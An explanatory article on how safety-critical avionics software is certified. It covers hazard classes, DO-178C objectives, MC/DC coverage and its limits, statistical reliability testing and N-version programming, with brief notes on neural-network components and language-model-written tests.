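# Testing versus Analysis and Model-Based Development for Safety-Critical Software, Including Software Learned from Data

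## What certification asks of safety-critical software

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the software that moves an airliner's control surfaces or applies a car's brakes. In civil aviation, the developer has to gather evidence that the software is fit for use, and a regulator has to accept that evidence before the aircraft carries passengers. Most of it has come from tests that trace back to written requirements. Developers can now replace some of those tests with mathematical proof about the code, or with work on an executable model of the design, but each replacement brings its own assumptions. Software whose behaviour comes from training on data is harder to certify, because much of the established evidence depends on somebody having written the behaviour down first. Aviation is the most useful field for studying these problems because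 its rules state most exactly which kinds of evidence may replace others.

### From a hazard to a number

An airliner's elevators are the hinged surfaces on its tail that pitch its nose up or down. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to a computer instead of pulling a cable to the elevators, and software calculates how far they should move.

Before anyone writes that software, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped working or worked wrongly. How the function is built hardly matters at this stage. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives an example in its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A system that predicts windshear may contain complicated software, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and no prediction at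 all. The worst case for the elevators is that a computer drives them to full deflection with nothing to stop it, which can leave the crew unable to fly on and land safely. The FAA normally puts any failure condition of that kind in the most severe of its five classes.

| Class | What the failure does | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |
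| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra work | about 10⁻³ or less |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement |

The 10⁻⁹ figure is based on a rough estimate. In the 1960s, while certifying Concorde, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-caused catastrophes together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that it had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share,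 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA has kept the figure because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. It allows some slack, so a calculated value three times the limit can still pass, but it warns that meeting the number alone is not enough.

In addition to the numerical limit, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Designers therefore arrange systems so that a catastrophe requires a combination of failures. Suppose the elevator computer sends a dangerous command once in a million hours, and a separate monitor is meant to catch it, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monitor has already failed unnoticed. The catastrophe requires both failures, so its rate is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the limit. The FAA uses the same figures in its illustration. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule change that accompanied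 the guidance, limits how far a design may depend on a part that can fail silently in this way.

All of this arithmetic assumes that the two failures have nothing to do with each other.

### Why software gets a level and not a failure rate

Software does not fit that assumption. A relay fails because it ages or overheats, and its maker can run a thousand of them and count the failures. A program does not wear out, and the copy on its ten-thousandth flight is identical to the one on its first. Any fault in it was introduced when someone wrote the code or the requirement for it, so every aircraft in the fleet has the same fault and will encounter it on the same inputs.

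Suppose the elevator program and its monitor take their airspeed limits from the same table, and one entry is wrong. At that airspeed the computer sends a dangerous command and the monitor does not flag it. The factor of one in a thousand no longer applies, because the monitor misses this error every time even though it has not failed. A spare computer running the same program would miss it too. The FAA therefore lists mistakes in requirements, design and implementation among the common causes that can defeat redundancy, and it counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

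One can still define a failure rate for software as the rate at which ordinary flying supplies inputs that trigger a fault. But demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour through testing would take on the order of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing may still suit simple systems, but that engineers may be unable to determine all the states of complex or highly integrated ones, let alone test each one.

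For such systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The work must be more rigorous when a failure would be worse, and software has five grades of rigour, called design assurance levels. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, such as the elevator software. Level B is for hazardous conditions, C for major, D for minor and E for those with no safety effect.

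Meeting level A does not show that software has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. Nobody has a method for converting a list of completed checks into a probability, and the numerical targets apply only to what the FAA calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, which exclude software errors such as a misplaced minus sign. The safety case for the elevators therefore combines a calculation for the hardware with a record of careful work for the software.

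### The chain from requirement to code

DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, sets out what that record must contain. RTCA, an American body that develops aviation standards, published it in December 2011 together with its European counterpart EUROCAE. *Explicate ’78*, by the NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018), traces the series back to 1982 and credits the 1992 edition, DO-178B, with establishing the present levels A to E. DO-178C is not a law. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the regulator, the FAA, recognizes it as an acceptable means of showing compliance, but applicants may propose another.

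DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, along with activities that would satisfy each one and descriptions of the evidence that it has been satisfied. Level A has 71 objectives, level B 69, level C 62, level D 26 and level E none. At level A, 30 of the objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking. That number falls to 18 at level B, 5 at level C and 2 at level D. Much of the difference between levels A and B is therefore in how many objectives require an independent check.

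The objectives also differ in kind. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway made a preliminary sorting of the 71 at level A and judged that 21 bear directly on whether the software is correct, such as the objective that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements. Another 36 bear on how much confidence to have in that correctness. These include the objective that tests execute every statement in the code, because a program can be correct even if its tests skipped a line, but there is less reason to believe it is. The remaining 14 set the context, for instance by having the developer define the activities in advance.

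The backbone of DO-178C is a chain of documents, each more detailed than the one above it. For an invented and much simplified piece of the elevator software it might run like this:

- **System requirement.** The elevators shall never move further than the tail can bear at the current airspeed.
- **High-level requirement.** The software shall limit the commanded deflection to the value in a given table for the measured airspeed. If the airspeed signal is invalid, it shall use the smallest value in the table.
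- **Low-level requirement.** A function takes an airspeed *v* and a requested deflection *d*. If the size of *d* is at most *T(v)*, it returns *d*. Otherwise it returns *T(v)* with the sign of *d*. Between table entries, *T* follows a straight line.
- **Source code.** A dozen lines in the language C.
- **Executable code.** What the compiler makes of those lines, and the only item in the chain that ever flies.

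A high-level requirement says what the software must do, and a low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from it. The design consists of the low-level requirements and the software architecture, which defines how the parts fit together. In the argument that Holloway and Graydon reconstruct from DO-178C, the developer at level D only has to connect the executable code to the high-level requirements, and low-level requirements first appear at level C.

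For traceability, the developer documents links from each requirement down to the code that implements it and the evidence used to check it, and back up again. Following the links down exposes requirements that nobody implemented, and following them up exposes code that no requirement calls for, which is at least as worrying in an aircraft. Some requirements don't come from a higher-level one. The straight line between table entries, for example, was a designer's choice. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and the developer must send them back to the engineers who did the hazard assessment, in case the choice has made something unsafe.

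That return trip matters because every check in the chain compares an item with the one above it, and the top item has nothing above it. Holloway finds an unstated assumption here, that correct software will be safe if the separate system safety process was adequate and passed down the right requirements. The industry's record fits this reading. Moy, Ledinot, Delseny and colleagues (2013) reported in *Testing or Formal Verification* that no deaths since 1992 had come from faulty implementation of software requirements. That finding doesn't cover faults in the requirements themselves. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software that did what its requirements specified repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading.

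It is hard to say how much of the good record is due to DO-178C. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what that would mean. Nearly all airliner software follows the same standard, so there is no comparison group. The record may also be due to experienced developers, cautious designs and pilots who can step in.

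### Reviews, analyses and tests

Checking each link in the chain is called verification. According to Moy and colleagues, it can cost up to seven times as much as all other development activities combined. DO-178C recognises three kinds of evidence for it.

In a review, a person reads the documents and judges them. The reviewer of the elevator function compares the low-level requirement with the high-level one, usually using a checklist, and might notice that the low-level requirement omits the invalid airspeed signal. This doesn't require a tool that can interpret the documents, but the result depends on who the reviewer is and how tired they are.

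An analysis is an examination that another engineer could repeat with the same result. Airbus, for example, uses tools that calculate the longest time a program can take to run from its executable code. The result can hold for every possible input if the tool models the program and processor accurately, so engineers don't have to find the slowest case by timing test runs.

A test runs the executable code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with those the requirements specify. Some tests use normal inputs, such as a valid airspeed and a modest deflection. Others check robustness with inputs outside the normal range, such as a negative airspeed. Testing is the most direct of the three because it runs the real compiled program, but it covers only the chosen inputs. At level A, the tests must therefore also satisfy modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a strict measure of how thoroughly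 they exercised the code.

In the basic scheme, reviews and analyses cover the documents and source code, and tests determine whether the executable code meets its requirements. Three companion documents that the FAA recognises along with DO-178C change this division. DO-331 covers model-based development, in which an executable model serves as requirement or design and a tool often generates code from it. DO-333 covers formal methods, which apply mathematical analysis to a mathematically defined model of the software. It allows proof to replace some tests. DO-330 covers tool qualification, the evidence that a developer can trust a tool whose output nobody otherwise checks.

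ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, adapts the general industrial standard IEC 61508. Both also grade the required rigour by risk. The automotive grade depends on how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver can control it, as well as on severity. Both standards set numerical targets for random hardware failures and treat design faults separately. For software, they rely heavily on tables of recommended techniques, whereas DO-178C sets objectives and leaves the developer to propose how to meet them.

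### What training a neural network means

In every case so far, a person decided what the software should do and wrote it down, whereas a neural network learns its behaviour from examples. The network is a function that uses a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, *w*, to turn an input *x*, such as a camera image of a runway, into an output, such as the runway's position. It consists of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. The developers collect many example images labelled with the correct answers and define a loss *L(w)*, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones on average. An algorithm then calculates which way to change each weight to lower the loss and takes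 a small step in that direction: *w* becomes *w* − *η*∇*L(w)*, where ∇*L(w)* is the slope of the loss and *η* sets the size of the step. After thousands or millions of such steps, usually on small batches of examples, the loss is low. The developers then test the network on examples they kept out of training, and for use in a safety-critical system they would normally freeze the weights. The result is called a learned component. The code that runs it is short, mostly multiplication and addition, and nearly everything that distinguishes a runway detector from a network that recognises cats is in the weights, which no programmer wrote. The hazard assessment still depends on what a failure would do to the aircraft, not on how the software was made, so a network in sole charge of the elevators would start at level A, like the dozen lines of C.

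## How requirements-based testing and code coverage work

### Writing the tests

A programmer who has just written the dozen lines of C that limit the elevators knows which cases the code handles and tends to test those. Under DO-178C, the tester instead derives both the test inputs and the expected output from the requirement.

Nobody can try every combination of airspeed and deflection, so testers group the inputs that a requirement treats alike and pick a few from each group. They favour values just below, on and just above each boundary, because mistakes tend to occur there, as Sun, Brain and colleagues explain in *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics*. Suppose the elevator table allows 10° at 250 knots and 8° at 300 knots, and its smallest value is 3°. The tests might begin like this:

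| Airspeed | Requested deflection | Expected output | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 knots | 9.9° | 9.9° | just inside the limit |
| 250 knots | 10.0° | 10.0° | on the limit |
| 250 knots | 10.1° | 10.0° | just outside the limit |
| 250 knots | −10.1° | −10.0° | the same in the other direction |
| 275 knots | 9.5° | 9.0° | the straight line between table entries |
| signal invalid | 9.5° | 3.0° | robustness |
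| −40 knots, signal valid | 9.5° | not stated | robustness |

The test at −10.1° would catch the error if the programmer forgot the sign, a mistake that would move the elevators hard in the wrong direction. The negative airspeed has no expected output because the requirement doesn't cover it. The tester shouldn't invent one, but should ask whoever wrote the requirement before running any tests.

The tests then run on the compiled program. In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues describe how Airbus traditionally tested level A software. Engineers tested every C function and assembly routine separately on the target hardware. They worked out the inputs and expected outputs by hand from low-level requirements written in informal pseudo-code, and their peers reviewed the tests. Integration tests checked the program against its high-level requirements.

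### Measuring what the tests reached

Passing every test means little if the tests are poor, so the developer also has to check the tests. Reviewers confirm that the tests cover every requirement adequately. A tool then measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code ran during the tests, and records which parts ran.

The design assurance level determines how detailed the record must be. Suppose a further requirement defines the airspeed signal as invalid when the two airspeed sensors disagree (A) while the aircraft is in the air (B), or when the air data computer reports a fault (C). A, B and C are conditions, which are true-or-false expressions that contain no *and*, *or* or *not*. The whole expression, (A and B) or C, is a decision. In the code, an *if* statement evaluates the decision and switches to the smallest value in the table when the decision is true.

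| Criterion | What the tests must do | Levels | Fewest tests for this *if* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | run every statement | A, B, C | 1 |
| Decision coverage | make every decision come out both true and false, and use every entry and exit point | A, B | 2 |
| MC/DC | in addition, give every condition both values and show that it can change the outcome on its own | A | 4 |
| Every combination | try all the possible values of A, B and C together | none | 8 |

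Level D software needs tests of its high-level requirements but no structural coverage.

To show that a condition can change the outcome on its own, the tester needs two tests that differ only in that condition and give different outcomes. Each test can be written as the values of A, B and C in order, so TTF means that A and B are true and C is false. TTF makes the decision true and FTF makes it false, which shows that A can change the outcome on its own. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFT and TFF show it for C. Four tests are enough because TTF and TFF each belong to two pairs.

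MC/DC requires at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* different conditions, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024. Hayhurst and Veerhusen write in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that the criterion's inventors wanted most of the confidence of exhaustive testing with much less effort. MC/DC is also used outside aviation. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases for Singular Boolean Expressions* (2025) lists ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, among the standards that call for it at their highest integrity levels.

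### What a gap in coverage means

When tests leave some code unexecuted, somebody has to find out why. Dupuy and Leveson found most of the possible reasons when they tested the software that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a small science satellite (*An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, 2000). They tested it much as DO-178B, the edition then in force, prescribed for aircraft.

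Sometimes they had forgotten a test. For example, no test covered the case where the satellite enters one of its operating modes with its solar paddles already unfolded and should immediately return to the previous mode. The remedy is to add the missing test and trace it to the requirement.

In other places the specification was incomplete. For example, the code replaced any battery-bus reading below 1 volt or above 100 volts with the nominal 28 volts. This is a sensible precaution, but the specification didn't mention it, so no test derived from it could have exercised that behavior. In an aircraft project, the developer would have to write the missing requirement.

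One function, meant to limit the satellite's magnetic coils, never ran. It was unnecessary because another part of the program already did the same job. DO-178C classes code that traces to no requirement as extraneous. The developer may also have deliberately kept code that this configuration doesn't use, such as an option for another aircraft model, and must then show that it can't run by accident.

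Coverage measures the tests, and it loses most of its meaning once people write tests to raise it. If a tester found inputs that reach the unexecuted line and recorded whatever came out as the expected result, coverage would rise to 100%, but nobody would know whether the line was right. According to RTCA's clarification of DO-178B, which Hayhurst and Veerhusen quote, the purpose of coverage is to "complement requirements-based testing". The tests show that the intended functions work, and coverage gives some confidence that the program contains no unintended ones.

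### An error that survives full coverage

Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes A and (B or C) where the requirement says (A and B) or C. Here are the four tests from before, followed by the two combinations that would expose the mistake:

| A, B, C | Requirement: (A and B) or C | Code: A and (B or C) | In the test set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | yes |
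| FTF | false | false | yes |
| TFF | false | false | yes |
| TFT | true | true | yes |
| FTT | **true** | **false** | no |
| FFT | **true** | **false** | no |

When A is true, both expressions reduce to "B or C". When A is false, the requirement reduces to C and the code is always false. The error therefore appears only when A is false and C is true, which happens when the sensors agree but the air data computer reports a fault. Ice on both sensors could cause this, and the program would keep setting the elevator limit from a wrong airspeed.

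All four tests pass. The same pairs also satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code, so the coverage tool reports no gap either.

Replacing TFT with FTT gives another set of four tests that satisfies MC/DC for the requirement, and this set catches the error. No other set of four satisfies MC/DC, so with the minimum number of tests, whether the error is caught depends on which of the two sets the tester chooses. MC/DC doesn't require FTT, though a sensible tester would probably choose it, because the plainest way to test a reported fault is with nothing else wrong.

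Hayhurst and Veerhusen compare this kind of error with two others. If the programmer writes *or* for *and*, tests that satisfy MC/DC for the requirement will catch it. If the requirement says A and B but the code says A and C, there are eight possible minimal test sets. Six reveal the error through a wrong output, and one through a coverage gap. Only the set in which B and C always have the same value misses the error. They find no clear pattern for misplaced brackets.

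Splitting a decision across lines of code can also lower the standard of testing that MC/DC requires, without changing the program's behaviour. A programmer can compute "A and B" on one line, store the answer in a variable *t*, and test "*t* or C" on the next. Each line then counts as a separate decision, and three tests (TTF, FTT and TFF) satisfy MC/DC for both. No two of these tests differ only in A, so they don't show that A alone can change the final result.

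### Whether coverage finds faults

Examples like these show what testing can miss but not how often it does. Data on that are scarce, partly because companies don't publish the details of their testing, as Dupuy and Leveson point out.

Their own study covered about 6,000 lines of C. They tested each of the software's ten modes against the specification in a simulator, then measured coverage and wrote more tests until they reached MC/DC. Most of the code that the first tests did not execute dealt with errors such as failed sensors. This error-handling code mostly worked, but the part for handling a bad magnetometer value crashed when a test supplied one.

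Another fault had produced no visible symptom. The programmers had changed the record of the solar paddles from a single bit to four, one for each paddle, but some of the code still checked for the old value. With all the paddles out, the program used the figures for a satellite with its paddles folded. The two sets of figures were so close that the simulations looked normal. The fault was found only because one condition would not change value.

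Dupuy and Leveson conclude that a criterion weaker than MC/DC would not have been enough, but they have less evidence for this than for the value of measuring coverage at all. One fault was found only because MC/DC required a test of the second condition in a decision, but it was harmless. The paddle fault mattered more, and decision coverage would also have caught it, though only because of how that line was written. They also studied only one program and did not compare MC/DC with spending the same hours on more tests of another kind.

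In a much larger study, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) made 31,000 test suites for five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines by drawing at random from the developers' own tests. They then counted how many seeded faults, which are small deliberate changes such as a reversed comparison, each suite caught. Suites with higher coverage caught more, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. But bigger suites tend to have higher coverage. Among suites of equal size the correlation was mostly low to moderate, and for the date library Joda Time it fell to about zero. A criterion close to MC/DC predicted the results no better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that the MC/DC rule in DO-178B might therefore add expense without necessarily adding quality.

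That goes further than their data, because their random suites rarely reached very high coverage, whereas a level A developer has to close or explain every gap. Holmes also co-wrote a later paper, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which rejects the method of fixing the suite size. Chen and colleagues point out that if nearly every suite of a given size catches a fault, there is hardly any variation left for coverage to correlate with. Using 231 real faults, they found that test sets built by adding only tests that increased coverage caught the faults more often than random sets of the same size. But when they cut a fault-catching suite down to the tests needed for full coverage, it often stopped catching the fault.

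Unlike the work on those Java programs, *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, included aircraft software. They studied four avionics systems from the manufacturer Rockwell Collins, a NASA docking system and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They used a tool to generate tests solely to achieve coverage, then compared these with equal numbers of random tests. On the four avionics systems, the tests generated for decision coverage, MC/DC and a similar criterion found up to 40.6% fewer seeded faults than the random tests. On the other three systems, the coverage-directed tests did as well or better, but still generally found fewer than half of the faults when the tester could see only the program's outputs.

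Part of the problem is that a condition can change the outcome of its decision without the effect reaching an output that the test checks. A stricter form of MC/DC, which requires the effect to reach such an output, generally did at least as well as random testing. Coverage also worked better as a supplement to another method. When Gay and colleagues generated random tests first and then kept a subset that preserved coverage, the subset sometimes beat purely random suites of the same size, by up to 13.1%. DO-178C is much closer to this approach than to generating tests just to reach a coverage target, because it starts with tests based on requirements and measures coverage afterwards.

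Developers who let a language model write tests usually give it the code, which reverses that order. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, collected 101,123 tests that eleven models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also detected more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. When they worked from the buggy code, coverage was a poor guide to bug detection. For example, one method should have compared two pieces of text by content, but it returned false if they were stored as different types. A model given that code wrote a test that expected false. Newer models may guess the intended behavior more often, but any test written from faulty code can copy the fault.

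### Why regulators trust testing, and what the record shows

Regulators have reasons independent of these studies to accept testing. A test can run the flight program on the kind of computer that will be used in flight, so it exercises the compiler's output and the processor as well as the programmer's logic. For HETE-2, however, Dupuy and Leveson had to run their module tests on a Unix workstation, where the tests could not reveal faults introduced by the compiler for the satellite's computer.

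Tests are also easy to audit. Each is linked to a requirement and has an expected output and a recorded result, and an inspector who doubts a test can ask to see it run again. Hayhurst and Veerhusen also devised a way for a certification authority to check the coverage figures from a developer's tool by hand, by drawing a line of code as a diagram of logic gates and tracing the test inputs through it.

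The other argument is the safety record, with no deaths from faulty implementation of requirements between 1992 and 2013. But testing was not the only safeguard. In the Airbus process that Brahmi and colleagues describe, engineers also review the requirements, the design, the source code and the tests themselves. Moy and colleagues report that Airbus had replaced some unit tests with proof on the A380, so part of the record comes from code that went through less testing. The record also includes only deaths, so it leaves out faults that a backup system or a pilot dealt with.

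Measuring how much testing contributes would require data on which faults each activity caught across many projects, and companies keep that data private. The record is good evidence for the process as a whole, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer kept the reviews and dropped some of the tests.

### What it costs

At Airbus, verification accounts for about 70% of the cost of developing avionics software. Much of that is manual work on small pieces of code. Sun and colleagues say low-level tests take an average of two days per procedure, including writing, debugging and review, so testing the elevator function's dozen lines might take someone two days. They add that people in the industry generally consider low-level testing relatively low in value.

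MC/DC has a particularly bad reputation. In a 1999 industry survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite, more than 75% of respondents called the requirement difficult, and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. On HETE-2, measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of all testing time, even with good tools. Little of that time was due to MC/DC, because only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition, and MC/DC is the same as decision coverage when a decision has a single condition. The programmers had kept their decisions simple by nesting *if* statements, which made the code harder to read and, in Dupuy and Leveson's view, more prone to errors.

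Sun and colleagues tried to save labour by generating tests automatically from requirements rather than from code. Engineers wrote the requirements for two Rolls-Royce components, a health monitor and a temperature sensor, as precise logical conditions that must hold before and after each function runs. The tests that a tool generated from these conditions executed every code statement in ten of the eleven subprograms and 68.75% of those in the other. Increasing this coverage required refining the written requirements and investigating how the tool translated them.

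## What failure-free test hours can show about reliability

The tests that DO-178C requires use inputs that a tester picked, often because they looked likely to expose a mistake, so passing them doesn't give a failure rate. Statistical testing aims to estimate one by running the finished program on random inputs, in the proportions expected in real flight, and recording how long it runs without failing. If this worked for the elevator software, the safety case could include the program's failure rate in the same calculation as those of hardware parts such as relays.

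### How long the test has to run

Suppose inputs that trigger a fault arrive at random, at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that the program runs for *t* hours without a failure is then e^(−*λt*).

A regulator wants to reject any program whose rate is *r* or worse. A program with a rate of exactly *r* gets through the test with probability e^(−*rt*), and a worse one gets through less often. If the regulator will tolerate a probability *a* of passing such a program, the test must last until e^(−*rt*) falls to *a*, which gives

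*t* = −ln(*a*) / *r*

The confidence level is 1 − *a*. At 95% confidence, −ln(*a*) is about 3.0, so the test takes about 3/*r* hours; at 99%, it takes about 4.6/*r* hours.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | The 95% test on one computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
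| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years |

These four rates are the FAA's limits for minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions, although the FAA does not apply them to software errors. A hundred computers could finish the 10⁻⁵ test in four months. A billion failure-free hours would not be enough to show a rate of 10⁻⁹, because a program with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of running that long without failing.

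In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure. They assumed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The expected wait was 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units. They added that fault-tolerant systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

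Computing has become much cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that checks the results are completely trustworthy. A billion simulated hours would show little about how the software handles ice on both airspeed sensors if the simulator never produced that condition.

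### Fixing bugs and extrapolating

Testers might hope to save time by using a reliability growth model, which predicts the latest version's failure rate from earlier failures instead of requiring a long run without any. They run an early version until it fails, fix the bug and run it again, and failures become rarer with each repair. The model fits a curve to that trend to make its prediction.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. As the experimenters removed bugs from one program, A1, its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077. On the fitted curve, each repair divides the probability by about four. A program that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the 10-hour target, and the curve reaches that value after 23 repairs.

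But testers have to see a bug before they can fix it. Bug 23 would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug that needs fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures are optimistic because they assume that a curve fitted to six points for A1 holds for another 17 repairs, and that no repair introduces a new fault.

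### Several versions of the same program

N-version programming is an attempt to give software the independent failures that make redundant hardware reliable. Several teams write the program separately from one specification, the versions run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority answer.

Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input a second, this is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Each version would need only about five weeks of failure-free testing to support its own figure at 95% confidence, far less than it would take to test for 10⁻⁸ per hour directly. But if the failures are not independent, the versions could fail together at any rate from zero to about once in a hundred hours, according to Butler and Finelli.

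Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

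Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. Keeping the students apart did not prevent shared mistakes if they all found the same parts of the problem hard.

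Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected strongly, calling the programming process casual, the problem small and the acceptance test inadequate. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiment whose published failure rates could be compared with theirs. A later UCLA study, which the critics cited as contrary evidence, had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

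Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument that program versions do not fail independently. Their data still show that voting helps, and they never claimed it was useless. A single version failed on 0.0007 of inputs on average, while three versions voting failed on about 0.00004, which is roughly 17 times better. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have been more than 600 times better.

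Engineers could try to measure how often versions fail together, but that would also take impractically long tests. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is about 10⁻⁷.

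Separate versions can still help when the system can respond safely to a disagreement between them. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for too long. The crew can continue the flight and land safely using backup procedures. Comparing the outputs will not catch an error in a specification that both teams followed.

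Cost used to be another obstacle. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program written to one specification, now that language models have made programs cheap to produce. Lower cost does not make the versions fail independently, and versions from one model could plausibly share more mistakes than versions from different people.

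### What a clean test should lead someone to believe

The confidence level in the formula describes how reliably the test would reject a bad program, not the probability that this program is good enough. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian reasoning, which uses the test results to update what somebody believed beforehand.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered somebody who starts from near ignorance. In a simple version of the calculation, every failure rate *λ* is equally plausible at first. After *t* failure-free hours, high rates look much less plausible, because a program with a high rate would probably have failed by then. The weight on each rate is now *t*e^(−*λt*). Averaging the probability of surviving a further *s* hours over those weights gives

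∫ *t*e^(−*λt*) e^(−*λs*) d*λ* = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year without failing.

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 airliners will fly 60,000 hours each, or 60 million hours in total. Even after a failure-free test of that length, the software has only a 50% chance of running without failure for the fleet's life. A 99% chance requires a failure-free test 99 times as long as the fleet's life, or about 6 billion hours.

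Someone who has good reason, before testing, to expect a low failure rate or to believe that the program may contain no faults can reach high confidence with less testing. But much of that confidence then comes from the earlier reason, which needs its own justification.

### Where statistical testing works

Systems that receive inputs rarely can need far less test time. A flight control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so its 10-hour mission contains hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. They doubted that many real-time systems would benefit, since slower systems usually take longer to process each input.

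Modest targets also make reliability easier to demonstrate by testing. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, because the plant has other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software met this target.

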